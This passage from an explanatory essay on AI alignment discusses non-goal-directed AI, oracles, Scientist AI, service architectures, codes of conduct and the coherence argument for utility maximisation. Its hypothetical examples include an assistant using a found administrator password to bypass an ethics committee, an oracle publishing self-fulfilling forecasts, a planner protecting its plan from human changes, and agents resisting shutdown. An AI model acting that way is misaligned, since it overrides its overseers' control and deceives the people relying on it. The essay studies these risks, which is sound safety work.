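- Raising all of them to 101 and adding 99 million people at level 1, whose lives are still worth living, does not make things worse.
- If the worse-off group is large enough, sharing welfare equally is at least as good. Let 99 million be enough, so that 100 million people at level 3 are at least as good as the unequal population.
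- Among equal populations of the same size, higher welfare is better, so 100 million people at level 4 are better than 100 million at level 3.
- Some population with excellent lives is at least as good as any population whose lives are barely worth living. Let the original million be such a population, so that they are at least as good as the 100 million at level 4.

The first three steps together imply that the 100 million at level 4 are better than the original million, but the last step implies that they are not. A utility function can't represent this cycle, because no number is greater than itself.

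One could give up a principle, as some philosophers do. Eckersley thinks it would be irresponsible to build that choice into a machine while people disagree so much about which principle to give up. Learning the objective from people would not help if the system still ended up with a complete ranking of outcomes, since that ranking would also have to violate one of the principles. He proposes including uncertainty in the objective. The objective could be a partial ranking, which leaves some pairs of outcomes unranked, or it could include a level of confidence, such as 70%, that one outcome is better than another.

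Eckersley proves that a partial ranking must leave open at least two of the comparisons in such a circle. If the system were unsure only about the last one, the other three would settle it by implying that the 100 million at level 4 are better than the original million.

Degrees of confidence in moral views don't help if the system averages over those views, as the gardening robot averaged over its owner's possible wishes when it could learn nothing more. When the views conflict, the system has to do something else, such as refer the decision to a person.

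According to Eckersley, a system that can't rank its options could do nothing, ask for supervision, choose at random, treat the options as equal, look for a clearly better one or do research to break the tie. He admits none of these is ideal. Hibbard's argument for filling gaps applies here, because a hospital that declines to rank two patients still has to decide which one the doctor sees first. Eckersley's proposal is most useful when there is time to ask somebody who is willing to take responsibility for the answer.

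## The case for AI that does not pursue goals of its own

Uncertain assistants, quantilisers and neutral agents all choose actions by forecasting their results and comparing those results with a goal. Rohin Shah argued in *AI safety without goal-directed behavior* (2019) that even a superintelligent AI need not work this way.

When he entered the field, he had instead thought the problem was to give AI the right utility function, so he worked on inferring people's values from their behaviour without knowing how that behaviour was biased. He later became pessimistic about this. He also noticed that most of what he had read about AI risk assumed a superintelligent machine would maximise some utility function over the long term. Authors rarely stated the assumption, which made it hard to question.

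Shah mainly argues that programmers can write an intelligent program that selects actions without searching through the possibilities and rating their consequences. He also denies that rationality would force such a program to acquire goals. One reader gave the example of logical reasoning systems. A pharmacy could use one to prove, from a database of known interactions, that two drugs are unsafe together. The program applies rules of inference until it has an answer, and it has no aims concerning the patient. Some utility function would fit its behaviour, but the reader pointed out that one would also fit a saucepan's, so the fit does not show that the program has goals.

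### A right goal or a safe way of reasoning

Suppose a company wants an AI to plan a trial of a new blood-pressure drug. It could build a machine that can maximise any function, then give it one that rewards approval of the drug and subtracts points for every side effect that patients report, although the designers meant every side effect that patients suffer. Since the machine compares a huge number of plans, it will probably find one that exploits the difference, such as a trial with hardly any follow-up visits and a forty-page complaints form.

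Shah would prefer a system that interprets a request as a competent colleague would. It might still misunderstand, but the result would probably be an ordinary bad plan, because the system would not be searching for the plan that scored highest under its misunderstanding. He hopes that safety would be part of how such a system reasons, so that it would make no sense to ask what happens if the utility function is slightly wrong.

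One of Shah's candidates is an assistant that accepts instructions in plain language and interprets them with common sense. It would let its owner give it a new task even if that left the old one unfinished, because it would understand that she doesn't want it to stop her. It could also learn the norms people follow, which he thinks are much easier to infer than their values, since most people seem to pick up norms very accurately.

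Designers could also build this assistant as a maximiser, with the goal of following orders without doing anything people would consider crazy. Shah does not want that version, because a small error in the goal could again be disastrous. His proposal therefore depends on how the assistant makes decisions. Two assistants might behave identically in every test, even if only one of them was searching for plans that scored well under a faulty definition of "crazy". To tell them apart, developers would have to know how each one reached its decisions.

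He places assistance games, in which the machine's actions serve somebody else's goal, somewhere in between. A reader compared such a machine to an engineer who studies a racing car to make it faster. Both learn about the thing they serve by observing it and trying things out, but the machine that serves a person seems to have less reason to pursue dangerous instrumental goals.

Shah claims that nobody knows enough to rule out a capable system without goals, and that the search for one is worthwhile because maximisers are difficult to align. He does not claim to know how to build such a system, and the practical value of his conclusion depends on whether anyone can design one that does useful work.

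### Tools and oracles

The simplest candidate is a *tool*, which calculates what a person asks for and leaves the decision to them. In the blood-pressure trial, a statistician might ask how many patients the company needs. By a standard rule of thumb, each group needs about 16 × (s/d)² patients, where s is the typical variation between patients and d is the smallest effect that the trial should reliably detect. If s is 15 points of blood pressure, each group needs about 144 patients to detect an effect of 5 points and about 400 to detect an effect of 3. The tool can compute both figures, but the company has to decide whether an effect of 3 points matters enough to recruit the extra patients.

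A much more powerful tool could let people browse everything an AI had learned about the world. One of Shah's readers imagined looking up Alzheimer's disease and finding a clear explanation of its causes in terms of a few other concepts, each with its own entry. Users could also ask hypothetical questions, such as what would happen if the company's patients took ibuprofen with the new drug. The tool would require a model that people could read, and building one is a hard problem.

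Tools can still produce harmful plans. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom describes an experiment in which a search program had to design an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular signal, without the usual component. The researchers at first thought the resulting circuit could not work, but it was acting as a radio receiver, picking up signals from nearby computers and amplifying them. The program had no goals beyond the search, but the search was powerful enough to find a solution that nobody had intended. A planning tool that searched for the clinical trial most likely to win approval might likewise choose one too short for side effects to appear. Unlike with an agent, somebody can read the tool's plan before anyone carries it out, but this helps only if the reader can spot what is wrong with it.

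An *oracle* answers questions on any subject. It may seem unable to do anything, but its answers affect the people who read them. Suppose there is a 30% chance that the trial will fail to recruit enough patients. If the oracle published a forecast of 90%, investors would withdraw and the chance of failure would really rise to 90%. Now suppose the oracle aims to minimise the average squared error of its forecasts, counting failure as 1 and success as 0. The honest forecast has an expected error of

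0.3 × (1 − 0.3)² + 0.7 × (0 − 0.3)² = 0.21

The gloomy forecast has an expected error of

0.9 × (1 − 0.9)² + 0.1 × (0 − 0.9)² = 0.09

The oracle therefore does better by publishing the gloomy forecast, which will probably ruin the trial.

One of Shah's readers suggested an oracle that never considers the effects of its own answers. It would search its world model for a fixed number of steps and then output its best guess. The reader argued that such an oracle could never deceive or manipulate anyone, because deception requires a model of how the answer will affect the listener. The reader acknowledged that it is an open question how to build one.

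If developers reward the oracle for the accuracy of forecasts that people have already read and acted on, training may favour gloomy forecasts even though the oracle never works out why they score well. Developers would therefore also have to score it only on data that its answers have not affected.

### A scientist that only explains

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a more detailed design of this kind, called *Scientist AI*. One part generates theories that explain the data, and another uses those theories to answer questions, giving each answer a probability. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who leads the project, founded the non-profit LawZero in 2025 to develop the idea.

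Bengio and colleagues treat agency as a matter of degree. It depends on how strongly a system pursues goals, how intelligent it is, and what its *affordances* are, that is, the range of things it can do. A person with locked-in syndrome, who is conscious but paralysed, may be very intelligent but has no affordances. Developers can make an ordinary agent less dangerous by narrowing its knowledge, restricting its actions or shortening the period over which it plans. With Scientist AI, Bengio and colleagues want to keep the intelligence and remove the goals. Restricting affordances alone would not be enough, because even an AI confined to an isolated computer can influence its operators.

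They would train the system towards a fixed objective that does not depend on what happens in the world after it answers. They would also ask it to predict what would happen in an imagined world where it does not exist or has no influence. In the recruitment example, it would then forecast 30%, because in that world no forecast frightens the investors. This removes the incentive to make a forecast come true, but the answer may be wrong about the real world if people's reactions to it matter. The company might publish the 30% figure, for example, and find that even this scares some investors away.

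Bengio and colleagues argue that people don't need an agent to design experiments, because a system that predicts results can help them choose which experiment to run. Suppose the blood-pressure drug is equally likely to work by relaxing the blood vessels or by making the kidneys remove more salt. Both theories predict that 70% of ordinary patients will respond, so a test on ordinary patients can't distinguish them. In patients with poor kidney function, the blood-vessel theory predicts that 90% will respond and the kidney theory predicts 10%. If the first such patient responds, the probability of the blood-vessel theory rises from 50% to 90%.

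A program could calculate how much each experiment on a list is likely to reveal and recommend the one with the highest figure. It would be maximising in a small way, but it would stop at the recommendation. The calculation leaves out the risk to patients with poor kidneys, so the researchers would have to decide whether the knowledge justified the risk. An agent with the standing goal of learning as much as possible might instead try to get more laboratories and patients.

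The same predictions could serve as a guardrail around an agent. Suppose the company does use an agent to run the trial, and the agent proposes doubling the dose. One theory, with a probability of 80%, gives each patient a 0.5% chance of serious harm from the higher dose. Another, with a probability of 20%, gives a 13% chance. The overall risk is

0.8 × 0.5% + 0.2 × 13% = 3%

If the company has set a limit of 1%, the guardrail blocks the proposal. A system that relied only on the most likely theory would have estimated 0.5% and allowed it. This is one reason Bengio and colleagues want the AI to keep track of several theories at once.

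Proponents of Scientist AI expect it to become safer as developers use more computing power. The training objective has a single best solution, the correct probabilities given the data, and more computing power brings the system closer to it. They contrast this with evidence that present AI systems become more prone to deception as developers scale them up. However, the guarantee holds only as computing power approaches infinity. A company can't use it to work out how far a system with limited computing power is from the correct probabilities, and the errors may be largest for unusual events such as rare side effects of a drug. More computing power can't make up for missing data either. If nobody has tested the drug on pregnant women, the best the system can do is report that it is very unsure about its effects on them.

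### Splitting the work among services

The engineer Eric Drexler suggested in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) that developers could get the benefits of a superintelligent agent from a large collection of specialised AI services. In the drug trial, one service might draft the protocol, another check it against the regulations, another predict how many patients would drop out, and another write the recruitment letters. Together, the services could do work that none could do alone. Drexler thought they could even automate the development of new services.

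Shah describes a version in which each service works for only an hour. A planner spends its hour producing a long-term plan. Another service then carries out the next step, leaves instructions for the service after it, and stops. Each may pursue a goal during its hour, but none is supposed to have goals for what happens later. A service that writes recruitment letters has no reason to resist shutdown next week, because nothing that happens next week affects its score.

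Much depends on how the company scores the planner. If experts grade each plan at the end of the hour, training rewards plans that look good to experts, including plans with well-hidden faults. If the company waits two years and grades the plan by the results of the trial, those faults will lower its score. But training then rewards the planner for what happens over the two years, and it could learn to include steps that protect the plan from people who might want to change it. The company can reduce this risk by grading short pieces of work whose quality people can check, but it would lose some of the long-range planning it wanted.

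The services may also behave like an agent when they work together. If each one passes on the instruction to get the drug approved, the instruction can persist for years even though each service runs for only an hour. Shah points out that one could describe the whole collection as maximising its total reward over all time, and says he doesn't want designers to build it that way. Designers would have to examine the connections between services as well as the services themselves.

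### Assistants with norms and a character

An AI assistant could be trained to follow norms, as a good nurse or lawyer does. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) defend this approach in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*. They argue that expected utility theory is a poor standard for AI because agents can be rational without following it and because it does not determine which preferences are acceptable.

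"Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment" proposes that AI should meet standards suited to its social role, and that everyone affected should help negotiate those standards. A drug trial coordinator, for example, has duties to the patients as well as to the company that pays for the trial. The company may want to keep a patient in the trial, but the patient has a right to leave. An assistant trained only to satisfy the company's preferences would respect this right only as far as the company did, whereas an assistant trained for the role would have to respect it regardless. Negotiating the standards may be difficult, though, because patients, companies and regulators disagree about what a coordinator owes to whom, and somebody has to decide what the assistant does until they agree.

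Anthropic takes a similar approach in the constitution for its Claude models, which it published in January 2026. The company mostly tries to give Claude good values and judgement instead of a fixed decision procedure. The constitution also includes a few absolute prohibitions, which restrict Claude's own actions and are not goals for it to promote. For example, Claude must never help anyone attack people with biological weapons, but it does not have to do whatever it takes to prevent such an attack.

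An AI with the goal of minimising breaches of medical privacy might break into a hospital's records to expose five employees who were leaking them, whereas an AI prohibited from breaching privacy would not. Such prohibitions also can't conflict with one another, because the AI can always comply with all of them by refusing to act. If Asimov's first law only forbade injuring people, the police robot would face no dilemma. It would hold fire, and on Hibbard's figures the victim would die 70% of the time. An AI that obeys such prohibitions is easier to predict in these cases, but it will sometimes allow a disaster it could have prevented.

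In September 2026, Microsoft released a 37-page draft code of conduct, intended to guide the development of its models in 2027 and beyond (Revell, 2026, *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*). The code takes priority over users' preferences and any particular task (Сизов, 2026, *Microsoft наказує своїм ШІ моделям не зламувати системи та не обманювати людей*). It sets absolute limits on such things as cyberattacks and nuclear weapons. It also forbids models to use deception, collusion or other means to prevent authorised people from directing, changing or switching them off.

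*Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control*, a September 2026 article in THE Journal, reports that Microsoft's code also requires a model to fail a task rather than work around the rules. Suppose the drug company tells its assistant to contact 500 patients by Friday, but the ethics committee hasn't yet approved this. The assistant finds an administrator's password that would let it mark the approval as complete. Under the code, it should leave the password alone and report that it can't meet the deadline.

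Like the layered utilities that Benavoli and colleagues propose, Microsoft's rule does not trade obedience off against success at the task. A code in ordinary language does not avoid every difficulty with strict priorities, because the model still has to judge what counts as working around a rule. If the committee's website is down, the assistant has to recognise that it may reasonably telephone instead but may not use the password.

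Writing these rules down also doesn't ensure that a model will follow them. THE Journal reports that Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training. Even after training on such a code, a model may learn to behave well only in situations like those its trainers checked. If trainers reward it for finishing tasks and seldom notice when it breaks a rule, they may teach it to do the opposite of what the code requires. The code does at least give people a public standard for judging the model's behaviour.

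### Why competition favours agents

The writer Gwern Branwen gives the best-known reply to these proposals in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016). Tools leave decisions to people, who are slow. Suppose a drug trial adjusts its doses as results come in, and a committee takes a week over each of 50 adjustments, adding almost a year to the trial. An agent that made each adjustment overnight would save most of that time, and a company using one could reach the market long before a competitor without one.

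Branwen also argues that agents will be more intelligent. A system that can choose which data to collect, which calculations to run and which other programs to use will tend to learn more than one that accepts whatever data people give it. If this is right, giving up agency makes a system worse even at answering questions. As in the example of the two theories about the drug, a predictor can recover part of this advantage by recommending informative experiments. But it would still have to wait for people to carry them out, and a long investigation may need thousands of small decisions about what to look at next.

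Bostrom adds that a general intelligence could profitably perform an enormous range of tasks in a modern economy, and that people could not easily replace it with separate ordinary software for each task.

Defenders of AI without goals accept much of this. Shah thinks superintelligent AI will probably be goal-directed by default, because of economic efficiency. Bengio and colleagues write that competition between companies and countries selects for more autonomous systems. They cite an estimate that human-level AI would be worth about 10 quadrillion dollars, which gives companies a strong reason to take risks. They think only global coordination can solve the problem, and hope it will be easier if safer systems can provide many of the same benefits.

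Bengio and colleagues also explain how a user could turn Scientist AI into an agent. A drug company could ask what it should do today to get its drug approved as soon as possible, follow the answer, report what happened and ask again the next day. Together, the company and the predictor would pursue a goal, even though the predictor would have none of its own. One answer might be to exclude patients over 70, because they suffer more side effects and would delay approval. The predictor could be completely honest in saying that this would work. Shah made the same point about logical reasoners, which produce goal-directed behaviour if somebody keeps asking them which action would maximise a given function. Bengio and colleagues would rely on guardrails, security and the law to stop people from using Scientist AI in this way.

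A ban on turning non-agentic AI into an agent would be hard to enforce, because doing so may take only a few lines of code. Rules about particular activities may work better. Many drug trials, for example, have an independent committee that reviews the safety data and can recommend stopping the trial. A regulator can refuse to approve the drug if the company lets an agent replace that committee, so a faster agent gives the company no advantage in this role. Competition favours agents most strongly where no one can impose such a rule.

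### Agents in use by late 2026

The systems companies have deployed so far largely support Branwen's prediction. Large language models began as text predictors. Companies then trained them to follow instructions, connected them to other programs and put them in a loop where the model issues a command, reads the result and chooses the next command. Bengio and colleagues describe much the same procedure for turning a predictor into an agent. By late 2026, the leading companies' models often worked as agents and could finish software projects that would take a skilled person a day or more.

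Microsoft's plans show how strong the pressure to build agents is. Microsoft AI's *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* describes the AI the company wants as focused on particular problems and kept within limits, not an unlimited entity "with high degrees of autonomy". Yet Microsoft's code forbids its models from colluding to avoid shutdown, a rule that would have little purpose if the company expected them only to answer questions. Сизов reports that the code came out after a series of incidents with rogue agents had drawn attention to AI safety.

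AI tools are still in use. AlphaFold, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins, became widely used in biology without acting on the world, and two of its developers shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. People also still use chatbots to answer questions. Tools do well when the user wants a prediction and can check or use it quickly. They do worse when the user wants the whole job done, as companies often do with software.

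Branwen's economic argument therefore gives good reason to expect that people will widely use AI as agents, but it does not show that those agents will be utility maximisers. An agent might recruit patients for one trial on Monday, stop when it has enough, and recruit for a competitor on Tuesday because a different customer asked it to. It pursues a goal within each job, and may plan very well, but it need not have a ranking of outcomes that covers both trials. Its developers also need not have stored a utility function in it.

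Competition rewards agents that finish the work customers pay for, so developers have a reason to remove inconsistencies that waste a customer's money. No company would want an agent that paid $10,000 to speed up recruitment by a week and then accepted a week's delay to save $2,000. Competition gives developers much less reason to make the agent's choices consistent across customers, or to give it aims that continue after the job is done. An agent without such aims can still do harm during the job, as the assistant with the stolen password would if it cared only about Friday's deadline.

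## Do capable agents have to become utility maximisers?

Designers can choose one of these alternatives only if a capable agent would stay the way they built it. Some researchers argue that it wouldn't, because an agent wastes things it values unless it maximises expected utility, so a sufficiently capable agent will end up as a maximiser. If they're right, an agent with gaps in its preferences, or one that aims for a target, would turn into a maximiser as it improved, and its designers could only influence which utility function it ended up with.

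Omohundro put this argument forward in 2007 and 2008, and Eliezer Yudkowsky developed it in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017). It is known as the coherence argument, and it usually runs roughly as follows:

1. Unless an agent acts as if it were maximising expected utility, it will sometimes follow a *dominated strategy*, a course of action that another available course beats in some respect the agent cares about and matches in the rest.
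2. A sufficiently advanced AI will not follow dominated strategies.
3. So a sufficiently advanced AI will act as if it were maximising expected utility.
4. Agents that act this way pursue goals in the world, gather resources and resist shutdown.

### Paying to go round in a circle

Yudkowsky imagines a diner who prefers onion pizza to pineapple, pineapple to mushroom, and mushroom to onion. Suppose the diner has a slice of mushroom pizza and each swap costs a cent. The diner pays to swap mushroom for pineapple, pineapple for onion, and onion for mushroom, and ends up with the same slice and three cents less than if they had refused every swap.

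Circular preferences can cause losses even when nobody is exploiting the agent. In Omohundro's example, a traveller prefers Berkeley to San Francisco, San Jose to Berkeley, and San Francisco to San Jose, and so wastes a lot of time in taxis. Any consistent ranking of the three cities would stop the waste, but the argument gives no reason to choose one ranking over another.

A more serious example is a hospital administrator who wants only to save as many lives as possible. A liver transplant costs $1 million and saves one life. A dialysis machine costs $100,000 and saves three. If the administrator pays for the transplant while the hospital could still use ten more machines, the $1 million saves one person instead of 30. To avoid such mistakes, the administrator has to spend as if every life had the same price, accepting options that cost less per life and rejecting those that cost more.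 This rule is only approximate, because some options are too large for the remaining budget. The administrator can follow it without having a price in mind, or even being willing to think about one.

This also applies if the administrator values children more than old people. Suppose one decision gives up eight old people to save two children, and two later decisions each give up one child to save two old people. Overall, four more old people die and no additional children are saved. The argument is strongest in cases like this, where the agent already wants more of something and has limited means to get it.

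Yudkowsky also describes a money pump that exploits people who violate the independence axiom. Many people prefer $1 million for certain to a 90% chance of $5 million, but prefer a 45% chance of $5 million to a 50% chance of $1 million. No utility function fits both choices. If $5 million has a utility of 1 and winning nothing has a utility of 0, the first choice requires the utility of $1 million to be above 0.9, and the second requires it to be below 0.9.

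Suppose a coin toss decides whether the person gets to play at all, and a switch selects between the certain million and the 90% gamble. The switch starts at the certain million. Before the toss, that setting gives them a 50% chance of winning and the gamble gives them a 45% chance. They prefer the gamble at these odds, so they pay a cent to move the switch. If the coin then lets them play, they prefer the certain million and pay another cent to move it back. Compared with leaving the switch alone, they lose two cents if they get to play and one cent if they don't.

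The drone with a 1% cap on risk has the same weakness. Before the coin toss that decides whether it flies, it would pay to book the fast route, which then has an overall risk of 1%. If the toss means it must fly, that risk rises to 2%, so it would pay again to switch to the slow route. It can avoid paying twice by making a plan before the toss and sticking to it, but if the plan is to take the fast route, it has to fly a route that it now considers too dangerous.

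### An agent with a gap in its preferences

An agent with incomplete preferences is harder to exploit, but it could still make a series of trades that leaves it worse off. Suppose a travel assistant has no preference between a week in Rome and a week in Norway, and adding a £10 voucher to either trip doesn't change this. It does prefer Rome with the voucher to Rome without it. If the assistant has booked Rome with the voucher and is offered Norway instead, it may accept, since it prefers neither. It may then swap Norway for Rome without the voucher for the same reason. It would then have the trip it started with, but without the £10 voucher.

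The philosopher Ruth Chang suggested a pump of this form in 1997. The diner in the pizza pump prefers every swap, whereas the assistant could refuse either of its swaps without acting against any preference. Thornley therefore proposes that an agent should never take an option worse than one it has already turned down. Under this policy, the assistant refuses Rome without the voucher, because it has already given up Rome with the voucher, and goes to Norway.

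He proves that this policy never requires an agent to act against its preferences, provided that it knows what offers are coming, can work out what it would do later, and has transitive strict preferences. Suppose the agent gives up option X and then has to choose between Y and Z. The policy could make it act against its preferences only if it preferred Y to Z but the policy forbade Y for being worse than X. By transitivity, Z would then be worse than X too. The agent would have foreseen that giving up X led only to worse options, and would have kept X.

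Thornley's policy also protects the delivery robot that treats differences of less than a minute as ties. Without it, someone might persuade the robot to swap a 10-minute route for a 10.6-minute one, and then swap that for an 11.2-minute one. With the policy, the robot refuses the second swap because it has already turned down the 10-minute route, which is more than a minute faster.

A cautious agent could also refuse every swap unless it strictly preferred the new option. That would block these pumps but could make the agent miss a gain. Suppose the assistant has a booking for Rome without the voucher, and will be offered Rome with the voucher only if it first accepts Norway. The cautious agent keeps its original booking because it doesn't strictly prefer Norway, so it never gets the second offer. Thornley answers this with a broader rule he calls the Caprice Rule. An agent that follows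 this rule and foresees the second offer accepts at least the first swap. It may then stay with Norway or take Rome with the voucher, since it doesn't prefer its original booking to either.

### What the policy costs

The policy requires a good memory, because an assistant that forgot it had ever had the voucher might accept the second swap. The policy also makes the assistant's choices depend on its past, so two assistants with the same preferences and the same offers may choose differently. This makes them harder to predict from their preferences alone, but it doesn't leave either of them worse off.

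Foresight is a more serious requirement. The AI safety researcher John Wentworth, who wrote *Why not subagents* with a colleague in 2023, objects that real agents seldom know in advance which trades they will be able to make. Thornley replies that an agent can treat an uncertain opportunity as a gamble. If accepting Norway gives the assistant only a 50% chance of being offered Rome with the voucher later, it can compare that gamble with Rome without the voucher. He thinks it can reasonably choose either if it has no preference between them.

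One critic thought it could not. Accepting Norway might lead to a better trip to Rome, and otherwise leads to Norway, which the assistant doesn't consider worse. Surely it should prefer a gamble that might turn out better and can't turn out worse. Thornley answers that an agent with gaps can't follow this principle consistently. Suppose a coin decides the outcome of two gambles, and a £10 fee, like the voucher, is too small to settle the choice between Rome and Norway:

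| Option | If heads | If tails |
|---|---|---|
| Norway | Norway | Norway |
| Gamble 1 | Norway with a fee | Rome with a voucher |
| Rome | Rome | Rome |
| Gamble 2 | Rome with a fee | Norway with a voucher |

The principle ranks Norway above Gamble 1, because Norway is better if the coin lands heads and no worse if it lands tails. For similar reasons, it ranks Gamble 1 above Rome, Rome above Gamble 2, and Gamble 2 above Norway. An agent that followed it would have circular preferences and could lose money as the diner did. A defender of completeness can reply that an agent without gaps can follow the principle and avoid circular preferences, so the gaps are the problem. The example shows that an agent can have a good reason to reject the principle, but also that gaps rule out an attractive way of comparing gambles.

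### Would an agent fill its own gaps?

Wentworth once defended incomplete preferences, but later changed his mind. *Why not subagents* argues that an agent with gaps in its preferences can do better, by its original preferences, if it commits to filling those gaps. In the paper's example, John and David share a pizza, and each can veto a change of topping. Both prefer pepperoni to mushroom. John vetoes any swap from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes any swap from anchovy to pepperoni. As a pair, they have no preference between anchovy and either of the other toppings.

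Suppose that on half of all evenings they have mushroom and could swap it for anchovy, and on the other half they have anchovy and could swap it for pepperoni. With the vetoes, they eat mushroom half the time and anchovy the other half. If they agree in advance to give up both vetoes, they eat anchovy half the time and pepperoni the other half. Both of them gain, because pepperoni replaces mushroom and they eat anchovy as often as before. They now act like a single agent that ranks pepperoni above anchovy and anchovy above mushroom.

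This shows that unplanned vetoes can waste opportunities even when no one is trying to exploit the pair. Thornley replies that an agent that foresees the offers can adopt the same plan without changing its preferences, and that the gaps in those preferences will still affect what it does elsewhere. It can refuse to pay to make Rome more likely than Norway, whether or not Rome comes with a voucher. An agent with complete preferences can't refuse in both cases. His shutdownable agents depend on refusals like these, with histories of different lengths in place of Rome and Norway.

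Thornley also presents a dilemma for the argument: an agent that foresees its opportunities can avoid the losses by planning, while one that doesn't won't know it has missed anything, so it has no reason to change. The dilemma doesn't cover the case where something with more foresight, such as a designer or a training process, shapes a short-sighted agent.

Even then, filling the gap may not help. Suppose a short-sighted assistant chooses Rome with probability p and Norway otherwise. On half of all occasions, choosing Norway would have led to an offer of Rome with a voucher. On the other half, choosing Rome would have led to an offer of Norway with a voucher. The probability that the assistant misses an improved version of the trip it chose is 0.5p + 0.5(1 − p), which is 0.5 whatever p is. If the first situation instead occurs 60% of the time and the second 40%, training the assistant to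 always choose Norway reduces this probability to 40%. Training would then tend to fill the gap, but giving the assistant foresight would work better.

Gaps in an agent's preferences may also disappear gradually. Each option that an agent following Thornley's policy turns down restricts what it will accept later, so it behaves more and more as if its preferences were complete. Thornley accepts this, but says the process might take a very long time or never finish.

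Thornley is more worried that an agent may have no reason to keep the gaps in its preferences. An agent that prefers Rome to Norway has a reason to resist any change to that preference, because its future self might otherwise choose Norway. An agent with no preference between them has no such reason, because it wouldn't object to either choice. Thornley calls this a serious limitation. He suggests training the agent to value its present pattern of preferences, but wouldn't want to rely on that. His defence therefore shows that an agent can keep its gaps without being exploited, but not that it will keep them.

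### The missing theorem

Supporters often say that theorems prove that an agent must maximise expected utility to avoid dominated strategies. Thornley examined the theorems they cite and concluded that none of them proves this. The theorems of von Neumann and Morgenstern and of Savage don't show that an agent that violates their axioms will lose anything.

*Dutch book* arguments do concern guaranteed losses, but they apply to beliefs. Suppose someone thinks a coin has a 60% chance of landing heads and a 70% chance of landing tails. They will give up an apple for a promise of 0.8 apples on heads and 0.8 apples on tails, because they value the promise at 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.8 = 1.04 apples. However the coin lands, they lose 0.2 apples. This shows why the probabilities mustn't add up to more than 1, but not that the person must be able to rank apples against oranges.

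The statistician Abraham Wald's complete class theorem comes closest. Under this theorem, a policy for choosing actions based on observations avoids being dominated if and only if it maximises expected utility for some suitable set of probabilities. But the theorem assumes that the agent's preferences are complete and transitive. Yudkowsky cites Wald's theorem as the real argument, and describes his own demonstrations as "more like intuitive arguments that a coherence theorem ought to exist".

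Shah thought Thornley was being unfair, since every theorem has assumptions and people leave some out when they summarise it in English. He offered a simple theorem of his own. Suppose an agent can say how much it would pay to move from any possible world to any other, and no circular series of moves ever costs it money overall. Then its preferences can't be circular. Thornley agreed that this was a theorem, but pointed out that it rules out only circular preferences, and maximising expected utility requires more than that. It also assumes that the agent has no gaps in its preferences, because the agent must be able to put a price on every move.

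By the end of their exchange, they agreed on nearly everything of substance. If an agent already has complete and transitive preferences, avoiding dominated strategies does push it towards expected-utility maximisation. The philosopher Johan Gustafsson gives money-pump arguments for all four of the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, but his arguments for transitivity, continuity and independence assume completeness. Completeness is therefore the weak point in the argument, and it is also the axiom that designers of shutdownable agents most want to give up.

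The philosopher Adam Bales examines a separate problem with the continuity axiom. An agent that puts avoiding one disaster above everything else, as a robot with layered utilities might, will pay a penny to reduce the risk of that disaster by 10%, by 1%, or by a millionth of 1%. The agent hasn't suffered a guaranteed loss, though its choices may look foolish, because each time it gets a reduction in risk that it values more than the penny.

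A fraudster might try to exploit a layered agent by asking for £100 to prevent a disaster. Bales points out that the agent would have to consider whether the fraudster was lying and whether the £100 would do more good elsewhere. The agent may therefore be safe from this kind of exploitation.

Bales and Thornley disagree about completeness. Bales asks whether people can usefully model an AI's behaviour as maximisation, and suspects that a money-pump argument for completeness works for that purpose. He still thinks that the argument as a whole fails, but that its failures point towards better versions.

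### Would an advanced AI avoid every such loss?

The argument also assumes that making an AI more capable will stop it from following dominated strategies. Bales agrees that developers' work and competition between systems make exploitable behaviour less likely, but doubts that they will eliminate it.

Bales gives company boards as an example. Suppose three directors rank three plans. Alice prefers Z to X to Y, Bob prefers X to Y to Z, and Carol prefers Y to Z to X. Each director's ranking is consistent, but the board votes two to one for X over Y, for Y over Z, and for Z over X. Firms have competed fiercely for centuries, and many still decide by majority vote. Either boards seldom lose much from such cycles, or voting has advantages that outweigh the losses. Bales treats this only as suggestive evidence, and an AI could presumably search for its own inconsistencies far more thoroughly than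 a board does.

His main argument is a comparison of the benefits and drawbacks of consistency. An inconsistency in an agent's preferences does no harm unless somebody exploits it or events trigger it, and removing it doesn't protect the agent from ordinary fraud. A trading system with perfectly consistent preferences can still lose a fortune to someone who knows more about the market, so its developers might do better to improve its knowledge of finance. Consistency also takes computing power, and exact maximisation over detailed descriptions of the world is intractable.

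An AI might also have a reason not to make its successor consistent. Suppose an AI with the diner's circular preferences designs a successor that ranks onion above pineapple and pineapple above mushroom. The successor will pay to swap mushroom for onion. The original AI prefers mushroom to onion, so in its view the successor is paying for a worse topping. Any consistent ranking it gives the successor will conflict with at least one of the original AI's preferences.

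Yudkowsky accepts that perfect consistency usually takes too much computation, but argues that a powerful AI should still look consistent to people. If we could see it wasting resources by going in circles, it could probably see that too. This is a good reason not to base safety plans on spotting obvious mistakes. But an agent that kept gaps in its preferences by following Thornley's policy would not be making a mistake, so it would have nothing to repair even if people could easily see the gaps.

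Katja Grace, in AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021), treats coherence as a pressure on agents rather than a requirement. She lists four conditions that must hold before this pressure would change an inconsistent agent-like system. The system must be able to detect the inconsistency and change its own preferences, the likely losses must be large enough to matter, and the prospect of loss must motivate it to become consistent.

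The prospect of loss might not motivate such an agent. The diner thinks each swap is an improvement, so might conclude that going round the circle is worth three cents. A person would probably see the circle as a sign of confusion, but an AI that considered only one swap at a time might never object. Grace adds that people with power over the AI could apply similar pressure, although they would mainly want its preferences to match their own. She thinks the pressure exists but, for all anyone knows, may often be too weak to matter.

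Omohundro expected the pressure to be strong in an AI that could rewrite its own program. He thought such an AI would notice that its inconsistencies were wasting resources, express its goals as a utility function, and then protect that function from changes. Self-modification would certainly help an AI to meet Grace's last condition, and access to its own code might help it to detect problems. Omohundro's claim is most convincing for an AI with a clear goal and circular preferences that waste its resources, and much less convincing for one that loses nothing from the gaps in its preferences. Thornley argues that Omohundro reached his stronger conclusion by overlooking completeness.

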